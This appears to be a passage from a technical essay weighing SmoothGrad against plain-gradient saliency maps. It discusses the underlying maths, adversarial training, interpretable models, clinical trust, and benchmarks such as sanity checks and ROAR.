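The identity holds only for the signed average. In the ripple example at σ = 0.1, the smoothed score has a slope of 1.00, but averaging the absolute values of the gradients gives 1.44. The gradient is negative over a third of each ripple, and taking absolute values makes those negative gradients raise the average instead of lowering it. Using more copies or more noise doesn't remove the excess. The root mean square of the gradients, which matches MONAI's default up to a constant factor, is 1.73.

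Taking absolute values before averaging can change which pixel ranks first. Suppose one pixel raises the score at a steady rate of 1 and another adds only the ripple, 0.05·sin(40x), which has no overall trend. At σ = 0.1, their signed average gradients are 1 and almost exactly 0, but their average absolute gradients are 1 and 1.27, so the pixel with no trend ranks first. Taking the absolute value only after averaging avoids this problem and still gives a map without negative numbers.

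Mehrpanah and colleagues nevertheless prefer squared gradients, for a reason that also counts against the signed average. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the score falls if it becomes either darker or brighter:

S = −(x − 0.5)²

The plain gradient is 0. The signed SmoothGrad average is also 0 at every noise level, because the brighter and darker copies cancel. The average of absolute values is 0.16 at σ = 0.1, which correctly shows that the score depends on this pixel. Their analysis shows that whenever the noise is symmetric about the image, the signed average misses any part of the model's response that is the same in both directions.

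The right version therefore depends on what the user wants to know. Absolute and squared averages measure how strongly the score responds to changes in a pixel, but only the signed average shows whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the score. That direction matters for a feature like the dark crack in the fracture example.

### The claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) claim in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient of the score function smooth. This seems to contradict everything above. Wang and colleagues repeat the claim in their review without challenging it.

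The claim comes from writing SmoothGrad as a series. For a single pixel it is

E[f′(x + ε)] = f′(x) + (σ²/2)·f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8)·f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

where f‴ and f⁽⁵⁾ are the third and fifth derivatives of the score. The derivation assumes a large number of copies and a score that can be differentiated many times. Written this way, SmoothGrad is the plain gradient plus corrections from higher derivatives, and no single term looks like smoothing.

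But the left-hand side is the same average that appears in the identity, so the two results can't conflict where both apply. In the ripple example at x = 0 and σ = 0.05, the partial sums are 3, −1, 3, 0.33, 1.67 and 1.13, and they converge to 1.27. Apart from the constant slope of 1, each term is a ripple with the same frequency as the one in the plain gradient, but the ripples largely cancel and leave one with 14 percent of the original height. The averaging therefore smooths the gradient in the ordinary sense, reducing its maximum rate of change from 80 per unit of brightness to about 11. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) gives a related general result, that Gaussian smoothing does not increase the overall size of a function's gradients.

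The claim that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth is true in a narrower sense, because the method leaves the original model and its jagged gradient unchanged. The smooth gradient belongs to an averaged model that nobody has deployed, so a hospital that acts on the original model's prediction is looking at a saliency map of a blurred version of that model. This is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the method fails to smooth.

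The series also fails for the networks people use in practice, which are only piecewise differentiable, as Seo and colleagues concede in a footnote. In the earlier two-pixel classifier, the score is flat in the second pixel at a brightness of 0.45, so every derivative there is 0 and the series gives 0 for any noise level. The true average at σ = 0.1 is 1.85, as given earlier. The identity gives the right value because it requires no higher derivatives.

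Their second finding is more damaging, but it concerns VarGrad, a related method that maps the variance of the gradients across noisy copies instead of their average. They conclude that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. For example, the first pixel in the two-pixel classifier has a gradient of 2 in every copy, so its VarGrad value is 0 even though the pixel always raises the score. Sarpong and Commey treat VarGrad as a complement to SmoothGrad that shows where the gradient is unstable, which is safer than using it to rank pixels by importance.

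### Long proteins and short ones

The practical case for tuning SmoothGrad is that people have to read its maps. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more visually coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. The improvement was greatest for objects against a uniform background.

The computational biologist whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed needed a short list of important features. The biologist's models may take in an antibody and predict how well it binds to several target molecules. Biochemist colleagues then check whether the model has learned something biologically meaningful, which can mean studying how the highlighted amino acids interact. 200 highlighted amino acids form 19,900 pairs, while 10 form only 45. The biologist had plenty of computing power, so SmoothGrad's longer running time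 would be a minor drawback.

Averaging could make the highest scores in a map stand out more. In an invented map of 200 amino acids, 10 have a steady score of 1 and the other 190 have random fluctuations with a typical size of 0.5. The ratio of the highest score to the mean, one measure of minimality that Boggust and colleagues describe, is 1.9. If the fluctuations are independent from copy to copy and centred on zero, averaging 50 copies shrinks them to about 0.07 and raises the ratio to 8.5. If the software averages absolute values, the fluctuations stay at 0.5 and the ratio at 1.9.

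SmoothGrad is less clearly suited to this biologist. Its rationale depends on noisy copies that look the same as the original, and proteins have no obvious equivalent to these copies. A model often receives each position in a protein as twenty numbers, one for each possible amino acid, with a 1 for the amino acid present and 0 for the rest. Adding Gaussian noise to these numbers produces a mixture that no protein contains, and swapping even one amino acid for another can change how a protein binds.

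Boggust and colleagues also report that computational biologists like this one use proprietary models through web pages that accept a sequence and return a prediction, so they couldn't compute either the plain gradient or SmoothGrad. The scores-only formula doesn't help if the page accepts only real sequences. The interview is good evidence that some experts need minimal maps, but it doesn't show that a tuned SmoothGrad would supply them.

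Some tasks in bioinformatics don't call for a minimal map. Boggust and colleagues mention models whose inputs contain only nine amino acids. Nine scores are easy to read, and there are only 36 possible pairs. A user might prefer a fuller map, because a minimal one would save little time and could hide a weak but real effect. For these models, tuning σ until the map looks sparse would be a mistake.

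Smoothing can also lengthen the list. In the two-pixel classifier, it added a pixel that the plain gradient had scored at zero. A user with nine amino acids might therefore want SmoothGrad to get a more complete list, choosing σ to match the size of change that matters.

### Smoothing other methods

The same averaging works with other gradient methods, so learning to tune it may be useful beyond SmoothGrad. Smilkov and colleagues added it to integrated gradients and to guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, and found that both gave more coherent maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses it to map which pixels in a training image influenced a model, adding noise to the image and averaging the results. Improved variants such as AdaptGrad and NoiseGrad change how the noise is added.

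The identity doesn't automatically hold for these combinations, and averaging may not fix a flaw in the underlying method. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline scored the black crack at 0 for the earlier fracture classifier, S = 4·(x₁ − x₂). With noise added, the crack's score in each copy is −4 times the noise in that pixel. These scores average to 0 at every noise level, so the smoothed map still misses the crack.

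*A Step Towards Exposing Bias in Trained Deep Convolutional Neural Network Models* (2019) departs further from the original SmoothGrad formula. It smooths Grad-CAM++, which uses a late layer of the network to score broad regions of an image. The method averages first, second and third derivatives over noisy copies of the image, then puts those averages into the Grad-CAM++ formula. Because that formula divides some of the averages by others, the result is neither an average of Grad-CAM++ maps nor the gradient of a smoothed model.

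The paper suggests varying the noise level σ until the map looks satisfactory. This is convenient for a researcher exploring a model, but in a hospital it would favour whichever map matches what the user already expects to see. The mathematical case for SmoothGrad instead supports deciding what size of change matters for the task and setting σ to match before looking at the map.

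## Two other views: change the model, or rely on neither map

Supporters of the plain gradient and of SmoothGrad both take the trained model as given and disagree about how to compute its saliency map. If a network's gradient looks noisy, some researchers would instead train another network whose plain gradient is clean, so that nobody has to choose a noise level for SmoothGrad. Other researchers think no saliency map, however clean, should justify a decision about a patient or a prisoner.

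### Training a model with a cleaner gradient

The usual way to get a cleaner gradient is adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its prediction when someone alters the image slightly in the most damaging way. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. Adversarial training reduces the worst loss that a small change to the image can cause:

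minimise over the weights: average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, δ is the change to the image, and ε is the most that any pixel value may move. For each batch of images, the training program takes these steps:

1. Change each pixel value by a random amount no larger than ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every pixel value one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
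3. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε from the original, then repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

A rough calculation shows why adversarial training should clean up the map. When ε is small, changing each pixel value by up to ε can raise the loss by at most about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a colour image has a loss gradient of only 0.001. Moving every value by 1/255 in the worst direction would raise the loss by about 0.59, while moving each one up or down at random by the same amount would typically change it by only 0.0015. Small gradients spread over the whole image, which look like faint static in the map, therefore make a network very vulnerable to worst-case changes, and adversarial training pushes the network to remove them.

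Bansal and colleagues compared two standard ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, with robust versions trained to ignore small changes to the input. They used 1,735 images that all four models classified correctly. The robust models' plain gradients showed outlines, such as the edge of a goblet, where the standard models' gradients looked like static. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every image and compared each model's maps before and after. The robust models' maps stayed about 36 times more similar by rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order.

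Rank correlation can't exceed 1, so the average for the ordinary models was at most about 0.03. The noise had scrambled their pixel rankings almost completely, and the large ratio reflects this as much as the robust models' stability.

If adding noise to the input barely changes a model's gradient, averaging over noisy copies barely changes it either, so a user loses little by choosing the plain gradient. Bansal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps of robust models hardly varied with the sample size.

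But this steadiness applies to changes in separate pixels. The robust models were not consistently steadier under LIME, which hides whole patches of the image and records how the prediction changes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because the training covers only pixel-by-pixel changes. So neither SmoothGrad nor a robust model's gradient quite answers the clinician's earlier question about a lighter shadow on the lung.

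### Smoothing inside the network

A study from March 2026 adds a second ingredient. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from a network with a single layer, whose score is f(x) = H(w·x) for some weights w and some curve H. They prove that when the image changes from x to x′, the plain gradient changes by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ is the curvature of H and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A model with less curvature therefore has a steadier map. In the earlier one-pixel example, training that shrank the ripple to a tenth of its height would keep the gradient between 0.8 and 1.2 at every brightness, with no averaging at all.

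To reduce the curvature of a real network, Bhusal and colleagues combine adversarial training with a smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs each array of intermediate values from the first layers with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred arrays using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. This blur is part of the model and affects its predictions, unlike SmoothGrad's noise, which the user adds afterwards.

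They trained three versions of each network: an ordinary version, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and smoothing. They used a small LeNet for Fashion-MNIST (tiny grey pictures of clothing), a ResNet for CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs), and a ResNet built for larger images for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The results below are for the plain gradient, averaged over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

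| Measure | Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output-side instability (lower is better) | Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
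| Faithfulness on the ROAD test (higher is better) | Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| | ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The sparsity score is 0 when every pixel has the same importance and 1 when a single pixel has all the importance. Adversarial training raised the score a lot on the two sets of tiny images, but hardly at all on ImageNette, whose images are closest in size to a medical scan. It also made the maps change less when the researchers added noise to the image, and the smoothing block reduced the change further, most of all on ImageNette.

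Output-side instability is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the class scores among nearby images with the same prediction. Adversarial training increased it on all three datasets. The Gaussian smoothing block reversed about two thirds of the increase on Fashion-MNIST and four fifths on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network had the lowest instability on all three datasets.

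This result may be less damaging than it looks, because the measure divides the change in the map by the change in the scores. If a map changes by 10 percent while the scores change by 1, the ratio is 0.1. A robust model whose map changes by 5 percent gets a worse ratio of 0.2 if its scores change by 0.25. Adversarial training is meant to hold the scores steady, so it can worsen the ratio even when the map changes less.

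The ROAD test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels, and measures how far the model's performance drops. The gains are small except on ImageNette with smoothing. Comparing scores across models is risky, because a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels will score well even if its map ranks them no better. The study includes no SmoothGrad maps, so it doesn't show whether retraining gives a better explanation than a well-chosen σ on the original network.

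Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate the maps. The students saw 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with plain gradient maps from all three versions. They did not know which version had produced which map. They rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it led them to trust the model's classification.

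| Average rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58 percent chose the smoothed version as the easiest to understand, 27 percent the adversarial version and 15 percent the ordinary one. They often described the ordinary maps as too noisy.

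The study measured opinions and did not ask the students to make decisions with the maps. The trust ratings are also a little worrying, because on the full test sets the versions the students trusted more were wrong about twice as often as the ordinary networks.

### What the cleaner map costs

Both studies report how much accuracy the networks lost.

| Source | Dataset and network | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
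|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.59% | 56.25% | – |
| Bansal and colleagues | ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 68.86% | 50.94% | – |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Bhusal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Bhusal and colleagues | ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

For ResNet-50, the loss is 193 more mistakes per 1,000 images. No hospital should accept that in exchange for a tidier heatmap. The problem doesn't appear to have gone away in the 2026 results, where the smoothed network made nine times as many mistakes on ImageNette as the ordinary one.

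A developer with more resources might lose less accuracy. In the ImageNette experiment, ε was 1/255, about a twenty-fifth of the value for CIFAR-10, yet adversarial training reduced accuracy two and a half times as much. This suggests that other details of the training caused part of the loss. Bhusal and colleagues also caution that adversarial training can behave differently on larger models, and neither study used medical images.

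Both studies compared maps only on images that every version of the network got right. This hides some of the drawbacks of robust training, because it leaves out every image on which that training caused a new mistake and a clinician would see a clean map beside a wrong answer.

A developer who retrains the model still has to choose ε, the size and number of the steps, and the position and type of the smoothing filter. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter gave the plain gradient an instability of 10.01, better than the ordinary network's 11.03. For integrated gradients, the same filter gave 11.94, worse than the 9.19 from adversarial training with no filter. The best filter therefore depends on which saliency method people will use later. Testing another filter means training the network again, and with 40 steps per batch, the number used for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each update takes about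 41 backward passes instead of one.

The advantage is that one developer makes these choices once, so every hospital gets the same plain gradient for the same scan. Ordinary accuracy tests would also detect an ε that ruined the predictions, but no routine test detects a bad σ.

Most hospitals can't do this, because they buy a finished product and have neither the training data nor the right to alter the model. Even a supplier who can retrain the model would have to repeat the clinical testing, since the new network makes different mistakes.

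A hospital might keep the original network for predictions, to preserve accuracy, and use a robust one to draw the heatmaps. The heatmaps would then explain the wrong model. When Bansal and colleagues compared the plain gradients of the ordinary and robust ResNets, the average structural similarity was only 0.239, where 1 means the images are identical. Given their accuracies, the two networks must also give different predictions for at least 19 percent of ImageNet's validation images. SmoothGrad also explains a model that nobody has deployed, but at least that model is an average of the deployed network's scores.

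### Using models that need no explanation

A robust network is still too complicated for a person to follow, and its map shows only which pixels the score responds to. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, people should build models they can understand directly instead of trying to explain such networks.

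Her first argument is that an explanation can't match a complicated model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

Rudin's argument applies best to simple models that imitate complicated ones. The plain gradient describes exactly how the model's output responds to tiny changes to the image, so it isn't an imitation. SmoothGrad is more vulnerable to the argument because it is a linear summary of the model's behaviour over a whole neighbourhood of the image.

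She also points out that a saliency map may show which parts of an image a network uses without showing how it uses them. In her example, a photograph of a Siberian husky, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong class would have looked just as convincing.

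The same thing can happen with a plain gradient. In the earlier two-class example, the map for "fracture" was (3, 1), and the map for "no fracture" would be (3, −1). Software that displays absolute values draws the same heatmap for both. If the scores change at those rates everywhere, SmoothGrad gives the same two maps at any noise level, so tuning it wouldn't help.

Rudin's best-known alternative concerns criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and it requires more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules, found a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

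- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences.

The two had similar rates of correct and false predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge can read the whole rule list, see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and take that into account.

Rudin accepts that such models can take a lot of computing and expert time to build, but she considers the consequences of a flawed model worse. Supporters of SmoothGrad defend the time they spend on tuning in much the same way, but Rudin would spend that time on the model.

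Her evidence is strongest for data in tables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions. For images, she concedes that deep learning is much more accurate and that interpretability is harder to define, but she thinks developers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires a complete black box.

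*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* disagrees, arguing that many real problems are too complex for such models. It cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if nobody can see how it works.

*No silver bullet* raises a different objection, that people can misread simple models too. For a 30-year-old with five prior offences, someone working down the rule list would see that the person is too old for the first two rules and meets the third, and might report that both age and record led to the prediction. But age made no difference, because anyone with more than three prior offences gets the same prediction. *No silver bullet* therefore recommends computing explanations even for simple models. A program can do this quickly and exactly for rule lists and decision trees, but there is no such guarantee for a heatmap of a deep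 network.

A less accurate model could lead to better care if it helped clinicians notice more of its mistakes. Suppose a black box is right 90 percent of the time and clinicians catch and correct a tenth of its errors, so that 91 percent of final decisions are right. With an interpretable model that is right 85 percent of the time, the figure would be 92.5 percent if clinicians corrected half of its errors. It is doubtful that they would. In a 2020 talk, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors made by a transparent model than the same errors made by a black box.

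### Judging a single patient's map

Ghassemi worries that explanations make doctors trust a system too much. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of the talk, describes research in which experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but were as likely as non-experts to base their decisions on it. A doctor's stated scepticism may therefore offer little protection against a persuasive but wrong explanation.

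Ghassemi and two colleagues argued against explanations in a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarise the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025): explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but not whether to trust its output for a particular patient, because users often can't tell whether an individual explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition.

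Cinà and colleagues defend explanations in medicine, but they largely accept this criticism for images. If an explanation shows that glucose and body mass index in a patient's record drove a prediction, a doctor knows what those terms mean and can judge whether the reasoning is plausible. A pixel has no meaning by itself. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor recognises the kidney, but the network may have responded to something else in the same place. A smoother map may worsen this problem, because a clean outline makes it easier to assume that the network recognised a kidney too.

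Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding a black box better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which SmoothGrad maps did not improve diagnostic accuracy beyond the AI's prediction alone.

Ghassemi would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population, and she calls for aggressive audits for bias. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* lists tests that explanations cannot replace, including trials on patients from other hospitals and checks of calibration. A heatmap of a single scan cannot show whether a model is well calibrated, which means, for example, that about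 80 percent of the scans it gives an 80 percent chance of a tumour really have one.

Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals don't have to choose between testing a model and explaining it. They consider thorough testing essential, but clinical trials are slow and expensive, and the patients in them often differ from those in ordinary practice. If an explanation shows that a model is medically implausible, developers can avoid running a trial.

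### Finding the wrong cues

The most persuasive use of a saliency map is to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some of the images. The word identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's anatomy. Rudin opposes explanation methods, but she concedes that even one of these would have revealed the problem.

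*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a similar case, in which a review used saliency maps to examine AI models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The review found that many models relied on irrelevant features, including the portable marker outside the lungs. Staff tend to use portable machines for sicker patients, so the marker helped the models predict bad outcomes.

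Saliency maps are better suited to finding flaws in a network than to justifying a diagnosis. A map can highlight the lung even when the network's reasoning is bad, but a bright spot on a printed label is a reason to investigate. The developer can cover the label and run the network on the scan again. If the score falls sharply, the network was using the label, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the map.

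Choosing settings is also less dangerous here. A developer can try the plain gradient and several noise levels on thousands of scans, and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to check. Missing a cue is more serious, so a developer shouldn't tune the map until it looks clean and then treat the lack of suspicious spots as evidence that the model is sound.

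## Whether smoothing describes the model better or only looks better

SmoothGrad hides evidence from the user if the speckle in a plain gradient map reflects something real about the model, but it removes a distraction if the speckle is only an artifact of taking the slope at a single point.

The gradient is the exact slope of the class score, so the speckle accurately describes the model at that one image. The dispute is about whether the speckle means anything beyond that image. A user may want to know how the model responds to changes large enough to see, or what any good network would use to recognise the same disease. Researchers have devised several tests since 2018, and the results conflict partly because the tests use different standards of truth.

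### Training the same network on different data

If the speckle came from the task, two networks that learned the same task from similar data should have similar speckle. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Zhuorui Ye and Farzan Farnia (2025) studied how much a map depends on the particular examples in the training set. They imagine two training sets of n examples that differ in only one example, and a network trained on each. For both networks, they measure how far the map lies from the average map over all possible training sets. The stability error is the largest expected difference between those two distances. For the plain gradient, they prove that it is at most

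U = (1 + βc)/(n − 1) · (2cL)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)) · Γ

Here T is the number of training steps, c limits the size of each step, L and β limit how sharply the training loss can change as the weights change, and Γ depends on the sizes of the weights and inputs. The bound falls with more training examples and rises with longer training. For SmoothGrad, the bound is

U · (K/σ)^(1/(βc+1))

where K depends only on the sizes of the weights. A higher noise level σ therefore gives a tighter bound. Ye and Farnia describe this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but the exponent makes it smaller. If βc is 1, doubling σ lowers the bound by 29 percent instead of half. When σ is below K, the SmoothGrad bound is also looser than the plain gradient's, although the two maps are then nearly identical. The theorem suggests a trend but can't tell a user which method is more stable at a given setting.

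As σ grows without limit, the bound falls to zero, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the maps agree only because both become blank. The proof rescales the network's input so that it never exceeds a fixed size, which also limits the class score. Averaging a limited score over ever wider noise flattens it, so the SmoothGrad map fades towards zero everywhere.

Their second bound covers the fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient of the same network:

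fidelity error ≤ Λ · σ · √m

Λ depends on the weights, and m is the number of input values, so √m is about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image. Doubling σ doubles the bound. A bound of this form requires a gradient without jumps, but a ReLU network's gradient jumps. In the earlier two-pixel classifier, when the second pixel's brightness is just below 0.5, its plain gradient is 0, but its SmoothGrad value is about 3 even when σ is tiny. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound for the networks people use.

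The word "fidelity" is also easy to misread. Fidelity error measures a map's distance from the plain gradient, so the plain gradient scores zero by definition. If we measured distance from a SmoothGrad map instead, SmoothGrad would score zero and the plain gradient would look unfaithful. A rising fidelity error therefore shows that smoothing changes the map, but not that the plain gradient describes the model better.

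In the main experiment, Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared the two networks' maps of the same test images, both without smoothing and with smoothing that used 15 percent noise and 100 copies. They also compared networks with different training recipes and designs, including Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, two more recent types of image network.

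| Networks compared | Structural similarity, plain | Structural similarity, SmoothGrad | Top-500 overlap, plain | Top-500 overlap, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, separate training data | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet50s, different recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

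The overlap is the number of pixels that appear in both maps' top 500, divided by the number that appear in either. The plain gradients' overlap of 0.061 means that the two lists share about 57 pixels, and SmoothGrad's 0.122 means that they share about 109. Two random lists from a 224-by-224 image would share about five. The plain gradients therefore agree more than chance would predict, and SmoothGrad roughly doubles that agreement, but nearly four fifths of the top pixels still differ after smoothing.

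Similarity and overlap are more convincing measures than the plain distance between maps, which Ye and Farnia also plot. That distance can shrink simply because the values in the maps get smaller, and it kept falling as σ rose. Similarity and overlap improved most only when σ was well chosen.

### Noise from the starting weights

The speckle also changes when the training data stay the same. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of a ResNet18 on ImageNette, each from different random starting weights, and all reached a validation accuracy of 87 to 89 percent. They then computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each image:

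signal-to-noise ratio = ‖average map over the networks‖ / ‖standard deviation over the networks‖

The ratio of the shared map to the variation between networks averaged 0.59, so the variation was about 70 percent larger than the shared map. A ratio of r implies a cosine similarity of about r²/(1 + r²) between the maps of two randomly chosen networks, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same pattern. For a ratio of 0.59, the similarity is about 0.26.

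The ratio was unrelated to the quality of the network's predictions, so a network that predicted well did not necessarily produce a stable map. Starting every network from the same weights helped only a little, raising the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83 in a separate comparison. The rest of the variation came from other random choices during training, such as the order of the images.

Woerl and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, but they applied it to integrated gradients, not the plain gradient. The fair comparison is therefore between the second and third rows for each dataset.

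| Dataset | Map | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 |
| | Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 |
| ImageNette | Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| | Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |

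Smoothing helped on the small CIFAR-10 images but not on the larger ImageNette ones. The smoothed results come from only 50 images per dataset, so the small differences mean little. Every ratio is below 1, so even the smoothed maps varied more between networks than they agreed.

Averaging the maps of many networks works much better. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 networks raises it about 5.5 times, from 0.59 to 3.2. Two such averages, from separate sets of 30 networks, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91. Most of the speckle in a single plain gradient map is therefore specific to that network. It contains very little information about the objects in the photographs, but it could still accurately describe the one network a hospital has bought.

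### Scrambling the model

Stability can't be the only standard, because a method that ignores the network can be perfectly stable. An edge detector, for example, outlines the objects in a photograph and gives the same picture whichever network made the prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that such pictures can closely resemble saliency maps, and proposed two checks to catch methods that ignore the network.

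The first check destroys what the network has learned and tests whether the map changes:

1. Compute the map from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every weight is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Randomizing the weights changed the plain gradient's maps but not those from guided backpropagation. In one case, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could have found either one convincing.

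The second check trains a new network on images with shuffled labels, so a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". The network memorised these labels well enough to reach over 95 percent accuracy on the training images, but it can only guess on new ones. A useful method should produce different maps for this network than for one trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues found that both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. In their summary, they list only the plain gradient and GradCAM as passing the checks, but Ye and Farnia interpret the results as a pass for SmoothGrad too.

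These results rule out the most serious concern about SmoothGrad, that its clean outlines come from the photograph alone. They don't show which map is more accurate, because even a method that seeded a random-number generator with the network's weights and displayed the numbers as a heatmap would pass both checks.

A noisy map also easily passes the check of randomizing the network's weights, since Bansal and colleagues could scramble ordinary networks' plain gradients just by adding noise to the image. A low correlation between the maps before and after randomization is therefore weak evidence that the original map captured what the network learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may also lower the correlation by making the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A fairer check would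 compare the change after randomization with the change after ordinary retraining, which is already large.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by removing the pixels each map ranked as most important. If the ranking is right, a network should struggle to classify the images without those pixels. But it may also struggle because it never saw images full of blanked-out pixels in training. When the researchers blanked out a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, an existing network's accuracy fell from about 77 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5 percent, so most of the useful information was still there.

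Their benchmark, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", therefore trains new networks:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, from 10 to 90 percent of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

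A better map causes a larger drop in accuracy. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90 percent of the pixels from each image in Food-101 (photographs of meals) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). The SmoothGrad variants averaged the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image.

| Ranking used | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% | 44.3% |
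| Plain gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The plain gradient did worse than a random ranking, and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still. The new network classified meals almost as well as before even after the 90 percent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were removed. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares the gradient of each noisy copy before averaging, did far better than all three.

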